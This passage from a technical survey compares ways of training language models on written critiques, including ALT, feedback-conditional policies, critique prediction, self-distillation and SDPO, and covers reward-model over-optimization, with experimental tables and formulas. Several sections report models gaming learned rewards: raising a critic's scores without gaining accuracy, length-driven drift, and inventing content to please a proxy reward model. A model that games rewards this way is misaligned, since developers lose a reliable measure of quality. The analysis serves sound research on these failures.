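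$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\mathcal{M}(c^+\mid x,y)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective with a particular reward, so its solution is again proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Since $\exp(\log\mathcal{M})=\mathcal{M}$, the result is the formula above. For the three summaries, the objective is −2.50 if the reference policy is left unchanged. It falls to −3.10 if the model always writes the best summary, because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. The probabilities in the table give $\log 0.13=-2.04$, the highest value possible.

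As in RLHF, maximizing the objective means minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is now the distribution in the formula. But that requires the number $\mathcal{M}(c^+\mid x,y)$ for every sampled answer, and a person can't say how likely they were to write a particular sentence. A developer can only collect the comments that people do write. The team therefore reverses the divergence, which leaves the optimum unchanged, and minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averaged over all comments, good and bad. This is the same as maximizing

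$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big],$$

which is supervised fine-tuning on answers with their comments in front. No one has to compute a reward or decide which comments count as positive.

If the critic praises every correct answer and no incorrect one, the formula gives the reference policy restricted to correct answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct samples, has the same target. A feedback-conditional policy can therefore have a better target only if the comments contain more information than whether the answer is correct.

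### ALT: familiar words in place of new symbols

Abadal Lloret and colleagues first tested ALT with feedback that was hardly richer than a score. For summaries of Reddit posts, they sampled 96 summaries per post from a 6-billion-parameter model, had a reward model score them and labelled each fifth of the scores with a word from "Horrible" to "Excellent". The main comparison was with Quark, an earlier method that marks the same five levels with newly invented tokens. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those of a model trained with PPO:

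| Model | Reward model score | Average length | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.89 | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49 | 36% |
| ALT with five grade words | 3.58 | 46 | 50% |
| ALT with free comments | 2.82 | 33 | 33% |

ALT matched PPO while writing much shorter summaries. It used 19,000 training posts to PPO's 116,000, but the overall reduction in work was smaller than this difference implies, because the reward model had to score about two million summaries (96 for each of 2,048 posts in each of ten rounds).

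ALT's lead over Quark is more informative. Both methods receive the same five grades from the same reward model, so ALT's verbal labels can't have supplied extra information about the summaries. They probably helped because the model had already learned what "Excellent" means, whereas it had to learn the meaning of Quark's tokens from scratch.

The toxicity experiment has the same design. GPT-2 Large continued each prompt 25 times, and Perspective, a Google service, scored the continuations for toxicity. The highest score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.527 before training to 0.082 with ALT. ALT's score was 62% lower than the PPO model's 0.218, but the PPO figure came from an earlier paper, and Perspective had changed since then. When the team rescored the original Quark model, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 without any further training. If PPO's score had fallen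 in proportion, ALT's would be about 50% lower.

For dialogue, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each answer with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". Over 20 rounds, the number of answers in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by 50%. The team compared the ALT model with one trained by DPO, but not with one trained by PPO. The ALT model gave fewer harmful answers than the DPO model and did almost as well overall, though GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied both the training labels and the categories used to measure success.

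ALT failed to improve the model when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote free-form comments on the summaries. After six rounds, the model won 51% of comparisons with the one it started from. Abadal Lloret and colleagues found contradictory comments about the same summary, and they suspect that long comments are also harder for small models to process. The lack of repetition may also have contributed. The label "Excellent" applies to a fifth of the data, but a free-form comment may never occur twice, so the model has to recognize from the wording alone that two comments mean the same thing.

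### The feedback-conditional policy in mathematics

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the critic in both stages.

In the offline stage, the model attempted each problem eight times. The team discarded problems the model got right every time or wrong every time, then took one correct and one incorrect attempt from each of the rest. The critic commented on both attempts, and the model trained on every pair of comment and answer.

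In the online stage, the model received a positive comment from a pool of earlier ones and wrote an answer meant to earn it. The critic then commented on the answer, and the model trained on the answer with this new comment placed before it, in place of the original. For example, if the model was given "correct and clear" but wrote a muddled answer, it trained on that answer paired with the critic's comment that it was muddled.

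GRPO, the reward-based baseline, trained on scores from the same critic. Average accuracy was as follows, in percent:

| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback conditioning, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
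| Feedback conditioning, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline, feedback conditioning did slightly worse than filtering. With the online stage it matched GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics is too small to be meaningful, since half a problem on one of the two 30-problem competition tests would shift the average by that much. It scored higher than GRPO on one of these tests (25.0% against 20.0%) and lower on the other (7.5% against 13.3%). Training settings had a much larger effect. Making four updates per batch of answers instead of one, with a correspondingly larger batch, raised feedback conditioning from 35.3% to 38.7%.

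The team's claim that the method needs no verifier, no conversion of feedback to scores and no data filtering is true of the training objective but not of the experiment. Known correct answers determined which attempts entered the offline data, the critic saw the reference answer when judging correctness, and the critic's numerical scores determined which comments went into the positive pool.

The comments also contained little detail, because the critic's instructions restricted its summary to general descriptions and forbade it to say where an answer went wrong. A typical comment, "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", is close to a set of scores in words. Replacing these reviews with the vaguer reactions of a simulated user ("I'm satisfied with the final result") lowered accuracy in mathematics from 35.3% to 32.8%. So feedback conditioning has worked with short,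 formulaic comments, and the one attempt with long, specific comments, in ALT, failed. Repeating ALT's free-comment experiment with a critic as capable as GPT-5-nano, which is better at the task than GPT-3.5 Turbo, would show whether the comments or the method caused the failure.

The model learned to respond to the requested comment. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the offline model solved 68.5% when asked for an answer that would draw full praise and 17.1% when asked for one that a reviewer would call incoherent. Asking for an answer with "superfluous code" raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. The standard instruction-tuned Qwen model, told to expect the same comments, scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment it received. Its higher accuracy comes from its own training, but the small variation in its scores shows that a model doesn't adjust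 its answers to fit an expected comment until it has been trained to.

### Praise for brevity

Some positive comments praised an answer for being concise. When the online stage included these comments, answers grew shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which short answers earn praise for brevity and training on them makes the next answers even shorter. With comments about length removed from the pool, answers instead grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

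The formula helps explain why such drift can happen. If the user always asks for the same praise and training is perfect, each online round multiplies each summary's probability by its chance of praise again. The probabilities of the three summaries go from 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35 after the offline stage to 0.03, 0.19 and 0.78 after one online round, and to 0.00, 0.05 and 0.95 after two. This is equivalent to lowering $\beta$ in the KL penalty from 1 to 1/2 and then 1/3. Each round weakens the pull towards the reference policy and gives any quirk in what the critic praises more influence.

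Late in training, GPT-5-nano scored the feedback-conditioned model's answers lower than GRPO's, although the two models were about equally accurate. The team takes this as a sign that its method avoids exploiting the critic. But GRPO's accuracy had not fallen either, so the experiment shows at most that GRPO learned to raise the critic's scores in ways that didn't affect correctness.

### Three directions through the same data

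Given a set of prompts, answers and comments, a developer can choose which part the model should predict. Luo and colleagues compare the choices with three standard ways of learning from recorded actions in control problems:

| Training | The model reads | The model predicts | Counterpart in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Prompt | Answer | Behaviour cloning: copy the action |
| Critique prediction | Prompt and answer | Comment | Forward dynamics: predict what an action leads to |
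| Feedback conditioning | Prompt and comment | Answer | Inverse dynamics: infer the action from what it led to |

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the first distribution by the second and rescaling gives the third. A developer with a good imitator and a good predictor of comments could therefore sample answers from the imitator and weight them with the predictor, whereas feedback conditioning learns the product directly.

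Critique prediction, which the next section covers, needs more detailed comments than feedback conditioning does. When Luo and colleagues tried it on their own data, accuracy in mathematics fell from the untrained model's 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the coarseness of the comments. A model trained only to write comments such as "mostly correct but unclear" gets no practice at solving problems, whereas a feedback-conditional policy still trains on complete solutions.

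### Asking for praise that no answer has earned

If every summary the model wrote left out the lease, the training data contains no example of a complete summary, and asking the model for one may have no effect. The formula supports this objection, because an answer with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero no matter how much the critic would have liked it. The proof that training finds the right distribution also covers only comments that can occur in the training data.

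Luo and colleagues reply with an analogy to image generators. A model trained on captioned pictures of bananas on tables and of men surfing can draw a banana riding a wave, because it has learned the parts of the captions separately. Similarly, one summary might receive the comment "Covers the problem, but gets the length of stay wrong" and another "Accurate, but leaves out the lease". A model that has learned what each half of these comments refers to could combine the two favorable halves when asked for a summary that is accurate and covers the problem.

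This is plausible, and the control over code and correctness suggests that the model connects parts of a comment with features of an answer. But the reply depends on how a neural network generalizes, which the formula doesn't describe. The experiments don't test the reply either, because half the offline data consisted of correct answers. The team kept only problems that the model had solved at least once and drew one correct answer from each. A direct test would remove every fully praised answer from the training data and check whether the model could still produce one on request.

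Abadal Lloret and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their summarization experiment by labeling the best fifth of each post's summaries "Excellent". Examples therefore always exist, and the standard rises as the model improves. But the label means only that a summary was better than most of the model's other attempts. If all 96 summaries leave out the lease, the ones labeled "Excellent" do too. ILF can still succeed in this case because its critic can name the missing detail.

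### Successors that reverse the meaning of the comment

The survey by Tayal and colleagues describes the feedback-conditional policy but cites no replication of its results. Several methods from 2026 also place a comment in the model's context during training, but they ask the model to act on the comment rather than write a response that would receive it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message in a real conversation as the comment. In one example, a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence and complains, "I said YES or NO only." A feedback-conditional policy that sees this complaint in advance should write a full sentence, because that would provoke the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead tell the model to use the message as guidance, so it should answer with a single word.

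They then train the model to behave the same way without the message, so nobody has to write a comment at test time. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) has the same aim. The model writes a draft, then a second version with the critic's feedback in view, and reinforcement learning trains on both. These methods can use a complaint even when no answer has yet earned praise, provided the model can infer from it what to change. However, the user can no longer choose a different comment for each request.

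## Training a model to do without the critique

Reinforcement learning over several turns can teach a model to use critiques without improving its first answer, which is all that most users see. Song and colleagues trace this to the objective. In an exchange of up to $H$ answers, where answer $h$ earns reward $r_h$, the multi-turn and single-turn objectives are

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}r_h\Big],\qquad J_{\text{single}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r_0].$$

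The multi-turn objective does little to encourage a correct first answer. In most of the team's experiments, an exchange ended as soon as the model answered correctly. A correct first answer therefore earned a reward of 1, as did a correct revision after a wrong answer, apart from any discount on later rewards.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie. After multi-turn GRPO, 63.6% of the model's revisions were correct, but only 35.2% of its first answers were. Single-turn training, which uses first answers alone, gave a first-answer accuracy of 37.3%. But on Binary Matrix, where the model has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, multi-turn training raised first-answer accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for single-turn training. The paper describes the two kinds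 of training as similar on first answers, which overlooks this result.

### Moving the revision to the first turn

The team's first remedy is a form of self-distillation. The model reads the prompt $x_0$ (the post about the dog) and writes a draft $y_0$. A critic comments that the lease is missing. The same model then reads $x_1$, which combines the post, the draft and the comment, and writes a revision $y_1$. Training adjusts the probability that the model would have written $y_1$ from the post alone:

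$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big].$$

The advantage $A(y_1)$ depends on the revision's reward. Training makes the revision more probable as a first answer when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. ILF, by contrast, only trains the model to imitate selected refinements. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns continues alongside the distillation, with a coefficient of 0.1.

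The revision prompt tells the model to write a fresh solution and not to mention its earlier attempt or the critique. Otherwise, the model might learn to thank users for corrections they never made.

### Why the usual baseline removes the signal

GRPO would subtract the average reward of the group's revisions. If all $N$ revisions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. When each revision is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$. For groups of eight, the size the team used, the results are:

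| Correct revisions | Groups with no update |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

The more reliably critiques lead to correct revisions, the less the model learns from them. When 95% of revisions are correct, nearly all are worth imitating, but the model learns nothing from two groups in three.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the drafts:

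$$A_i=r_1^i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_0^j.$$

Here $r_1^i$ is the reward of revision $i$ and $r_0^j$ is the reward of draft $j$. Suppose two of the eight drafts and all eight revisions are correct. The drafts' average reward is 0.25, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Later in training, when seven of the eight drafts are correct, each correct revision gets an advantage of only 0.125. Whenever all the revisions are correct, the update is supervised fine-tuning on them, multiplied by the share of drafts that failed, so it shrinks as the model learns to do without the critique.

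The team also considered subtracting each draft's own reward from its revision's reward. This is usually noisier, because the reward of one draft varies more than the average of eight. It also gives no weight to pairs in which both answers are correct, although the revision may still be a good training example.

### Why the team dropped importance weights

As in ILF, the training answers come from a model that has read a critique. Multiplying each revision's reward by the importance weight $w=\pi(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi(y_1\mid x_1)$ would correct for this exactly, because the weighted rewards average out to $J_{\text{single}}$. With these weights, using the drafts' average as a baseline introduces no bias, and using the revisions' average only scales the expected gradient by $1-1/N$, or 7/8 for groups of eight. However, an estimate that is correct on average can still be zero two-thirds of the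 time.

The weights are unusable in practice. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the model's log-probabilities for a whole answer with and without the critique differed by 142 on average, a factor of about $10^{62}$. The average difference per token was only 0.13, or about 14% in probability, but it compounds over roughly 1,100 tokens. A few rare answers would therefore dominate the estimate. Clipping the weights to a narrow range still left training unstable. Leaving the weights out gave the best results, and the final algorithm does so.

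Song and colleagues call the resulting bias mild, which fairly describes its practical effect. But with a gap this large, the update no longer approximates the gradient of the single-turn objective. It is effectively imitation weighted by reward. The proof that the drafts' average introduces no bias doesn't apply to it, so the case for the final algorithm rests on the experiments.

### Predicting what the critic will write

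The team's other method trains the model to write the critique. Given the post and the faulty summary, the model learns to produce "It leaves out that the lease forbids pets". The training objective subtracts a prediction loss from the multi-turn reward:

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h-\log\pi(c_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Big],$$

where $c_h$ is the critique of answer $y_h$ and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A special prompt puts the model into the critic's role.

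It isn't obvious why this should improve the summaries, since the model only practises commenting on them. The team's explanation is that both tasks share the same weights, and that a sparse reward changes those weights very little. Take any direction in which training could move the weights. A sampled answer contributes $Z=R\,g$ to the estimated gradient in that direction, where $R$ is a reward of 0 or 1 and $g$ measures how the answer's log-probability changes. If answers succeed with probability $\varepsilon$, then

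$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid\text{success}],\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2\mid\text{success}],$$

and the ratio of signal to noise, $|\mathbb{E}[Z]|/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}$, is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Finding out even whether to move forwards or backwards takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts. The untrained Llama model solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, so it would need about 1,000. One training batch held 256 first answers, and at that success rate more than three-quarters of batches would contain no correct one.

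If the few successful answers resemble one another, training on rewards alone pushes the model's internal representation in only a few directions, even with more samples. Song and colleagues prove that such training makes little progress in the other directions while successes remain rare. Training the model to predict critiques can move the representation in those directions from the start, because every failed answer comes with a critique.

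The theorem is narrower than this explanation. It assumes that the answers still come from the untrained model and that the critiques carry a signal in the neglected directions. It proves that the representation moves but, as the team acknowledges, not that rewards improve. Randomly chosen comments could satisfy the same assumptions, so the theorem can't explain why accurate critiques would help more than random ones.

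*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests that critiques can be useful training targets even without reinforcement learning. It trains models on GPT-4o's critiques of error-prone answers from existing datasets. The resulting models outperformed ones trained to imitate correct answers by 4% to 10% on six mathematics benchmarks. They also matched SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning project that used 140 times as much compute. This comparison overstates the advantage of critiques, though, because GPT-4o supplied knowledge that the SimpleRL model had to learn by trial and error.

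Critique prediction worked here but not for Luo and colleagues, probably because their comments were short and general. A critic who works through a faulty solution and corrects it writes out much of the correct reasoning, so a model that learns to write such critiques also practises mathematics.

### What the two methods achieved

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on puzzles, mathematics and writing, using critiques from Qwen3-235B. The table shows scores for first answers, which the model gave without seeing a critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, while model judges scored the writing from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems. Feedback Descent rewrites the prompt without changing the model's weights.

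| Test | Untrained | Feedback Descent | GRPO, single-turn | GRPO, multi-turn | Critique prediction | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 5.5 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 | 83.0 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| AIME24 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
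| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 42.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 59.8 |
| AIME24 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories, 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.40 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.39 | 6.71 |

Both methods beat every alternative on all nine tests, but the margins varied widely. On Knights and Knaves, their accuracy was more than double that of GRPO. On AIME24, their lead over single-turn GRPO was less than one problem out of 30. Critique prediction did better on most of the puzzles and mathematics, and self-distillation did better on writing.

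The results on Shortest Path, where the task is to find a route through a grid with obstacles, suggest how critiques and rewards can work together. The model trained with single-turn GRPO got stuck answering that no route existed, whatever the grid. The untrained model couldn't use the critiques, solving 3.4% of the puzzles both before and after reading them. Multi-turn GRPO raised accuracy to 83.6% on revisions but only to 38.4% on first answers. With self-distillation, accuracy on first answers reached 83.0%. It seems that reinforcement learning taught the model to act on a critique, and distillation carried the improvement over to its first answers.

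Less of the benefit carried over in mathematics. The untrained Llama model scored 58.3% on MATH500 after revising with one critique from Qwen3-235B. After training on DAPO, the model's first answers scored lower, at 54.8% with self-distillation and 56.7% with critique prediction.

Critique prediction also lets a model criticize its own work when no critic is available. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, models trained to predict critiques improved more than models trained by reinforcement learning to write useful critiques. The gains levelled off after a few rounds.

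### Does the wording of the critique matter?

A second attempt might succeed simply because it is another try. To check this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so the benefit of the critiques came from more than another try and knowing whether the previous answer was correct.

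They also tried fine-tuning on only the correct revisions, which they call rejection sampling. This variant is the closest to ILF, and it did worse than self-distillation. They attribute the gap to the missing baseline, because rejection sampling weights every correct revision equally and the model learns nothing from failed ones.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) provides evidence that detailed critiques help. Its algorithm samples a group of answers, has the model refine them using critiques, and trains the model with both the critiques and numerical rewards. The paper compares three kinds of feedback: a verdict on whether the answer is correct, a verdict with the correct final answer, and a step-by-step critique. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, step-by-step critiques led to successful refinements 36% of the time, compared with about 2% for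 each of the others. Giving the model the correct answer apparently helped little without an explanation of where its reasoning went wrong. This limits the method to problems for which a person or a model can provide that explanation.

### A small learner with a very large critic

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic, Qwen, had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the gain may have come from Qwen's ability to solve the problems. Single-turn GRPO used only rewards, so it could not draw on that ability. Multi-turn GRPO included Qwen's critiques in training but still produced weaker first answers, which shows that how a model is trained on critiques also matters.

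The paper prints three critiques in full, and two of them contain the answer. In a Shortest Path example, the critic lists every cell on the route to the destination. In a mathematics example, it corrects the model's last addition, and the corrected sum is the solution. Critiques like these are also demonstrations, even though the critic was instructed to give hints.

The third critique, on a Knights and Knaves puzzle, gives only advice about method. The revision reaches the right answer, but its fourteen steps mostly list what the model should check and contain almost no deduction. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, training would reinforce the empty reasoning too.

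The test with bare verdicts can't resolve the problem, because it removes the larger model's knowledge along with the wording of its critiques. Training Llama directly on Qwen's solutions would help, as would repeating the experiment with a critic of Llama's own size. The same difficulty affects *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses GPT-4o as the critic and evaluates self-distillation and critique prediction as baselines. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* also warns that gains over several turns may come from repeated sampling or corrected formatting, and tests thirteen open models as both student and teacher to separate these causes.

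A critic can be useful without being a stronger model than the one it critiques. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but shows the teacher the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. The teacher has to guide the student without revealing the answer. In an evaluation of several leading models, automatic checks flagged a revealed solution in only 0.3% of cases.

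The training rewards the student for reaching a correct answer within a fixed number of turns, and it greatly improved the student's use of criticism. After training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set of problems when both received feedback over several turns. The skill also carried over to programming, puzzles and games. But the training did not solve the single-turn problem. In the experiments with Gemma 3 12B, supervised fine-tuning and single-turn reinforcement learning improved first answers just as much, and the new method did better only in later turns. This is to be expected, because the reward is the same for a correct answer on any turn.

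Klissarov and colleagues then add critique prediction, in which the model learns to write the teacher's comments without seeing the solution the teacher had, so it must work out the mistake from the problem and the attempt. The model can then act as its own teacher, so users no longer have to supply the criticism, though they still have to wait for several attempts.

### Marking up the original answer

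Hübotter and colleagues distil feedback without generating a revision at all. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model reread its original answer with the feedback in view and compares the probabilities it now gives each token with the ones it gave before. For each possible next token $\hat y$ at position $t$, the advantage is

$$A_t(\hat y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

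where $f$ is the feedback. The model with feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. Training minimizes the KL divergence between them at each position of the student's own answer, and it holds the teacher fixed during each update so that the teacher doesn't learn to ignore the feedback.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the student gave the plus sign after `n` a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the plus sign gets an advantage of −1.1. If the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 0.05 to 0.6, the bracket gets +2.5. The other tokens get advantages near zero, whereas GRPO would penalize every token equally.

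The teacher only scores an existing text, which is much faster than writing a new one. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the feedback must convey what was wrong. Song and colleagues point out that SDPO, unlike their method, does not directly optimize a reward.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful answers, which is closer to ILF, gave 42.7%. These figures don't measure performance on new problems, because training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back during training.

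The team also varied what the teacher could see. In this shorter training run, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Feedback in the teacher's context | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A correct solution from another attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both of these | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the student's original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

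With error messages alone, the student finished slightly below GRPO's final result, although GRPO had trained for longer. When the model also had correct solutions to learn from, error messages added almost 6 points. Including the original attempt hurt the results because it made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt.

Another experiment gives better evidence that error messages help on their own. It used nine problems so hard that the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of solving any given one in 64 attempts. The model trained on one problem at a time, using the feedback from its failures. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a model that kept the feedback in its prompt. GRPO would have had nothing to learn from until the first success. The experiment doesn't show whether the lessons from one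 problem help with another.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training also depended on how the teacher changed. When the teacher copied the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher that stayed close to the original model reached 50.6%, and one that never changed reached 48.8%.

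### When the teacher already knows the answer

SDPO produced much shorter answers than GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764. Hübotter and colleagues see the shorter answers as more efficient reasoning.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) identifies a risk in the same change. A teacher that has seen the solution has no reason to express uncertainty, and a student that imitates it may stop expressing doubt even though it still needs to check its work. The paper finds that suppressing expressions of doubt too strongly can substantially reduce accuracy, even when the model trains only on correct reasoning. The effect depends on how often the original model expressed uncertainty and how much information the teacher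 received. A fixed teacher also worked better than a changing one in these mathematics experiments, whereas Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite in programming.

Later studies report more mixed results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Self-distillation improved reasoning only when the teacher's way of reasoning was compatible with the student's. Otherwise, answers grew longer without improving, accuracy declined, or the model's behaviour collapsed. The teacher's token-by-token signal did not predict how well the trained model would perform, so it may not reliably mark mistakes.

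*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examines SDPO and a related method on programming, science, tool use and mathematics, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The methods' gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems. The paper attributes most of the gains to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. It also finds that the updates align only weakly with the gradient of expected reward. Overfitting is a natural concern for SDPO's programming result because the training and evaluation problems were the same.

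These criticisms apply less directly to Song and colleagues' self-distillation, which uses rewards to decide which revisions to reinforce, but their evidence has a similar weakness. The two methods beat single-turn GRPO by more than 40 points on test puzzles from the same program that generated the training puzzles, and by 2 to 8 points on MATH500, whose problems came from a different collection than the training data.

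## Turning critiques into rewards

Developers can also train a reward model on critiques, such as the comment about the lease, instead of training the policy on them directly. They then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The policy learns to mention the lease only if the comment has taught the reward model to give lower scores to summaries that omit it. As with votes, a reward model trained on a limited number of critiques can score any number of answers. But this hybrid approach is also prone to the main weakness of reward models, over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

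### Why a fixed reward model eventually misleads

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization without hiring people to vote. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the voters' place and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these votes, optimized a policy against a proxy and had the gold model score the results. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

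$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-N sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. At $d=5$ the gold score is back to its starting value, although the proxy's score has kept rising. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

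Noise in the proxy's scores makes some answers look better than they are, and optimization favours these answers. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this would only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to answers unlike any the proxy has seen. In the dog example, the obstacles mentioned in summaries early in training usually came from the post. A proxy trained on such summaries might reward the mention itself, and a policy trained on this reward for long enough could start inventing obstacles, such as a lease, that aren't in the post.

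Neither adding a KL penalty nor doing without a separate reward model works well against overoptimization. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training earlier, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on votes, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

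Collecting more votes helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, then a policy that has learned from $M$ votes and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most

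$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For $p=1$, increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 21%. The formula also suggests letting the KL divergence grow only logarithmically with the number of votes. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 votes.

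In this model, critiques would not raise the limit. The proof depends only on how many answers the judges have seen, so it would hold for any report about those answers, however detailed. Critiques can do much better than votes only if a comment on one answer also gives information about others. The comment about the lease does this, since it suggests that any summary should state the writer's obstacle. This cannot happen in the model, because the answers' qualities are assumed to be independent.

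Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. They did not test this, and they assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. That assumption may be optimistic, because each new reward model scores a policy that has already learned to exploit the previous one.

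### Asking the expert again

Ye and Benton built this kind of loop around written critiques. They had in mind tasks such as fiction and research planning, where an expert can judge an answer but has time to judge only a few. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the policy with GRPO against a proxy reward, which comes from a model about as strong as the policy.
2. Have the expert score a small sample of answers at intervals, and stop when the expert's scores fall.
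3. Collect the expert's critiques of fresh answers from the current policy.
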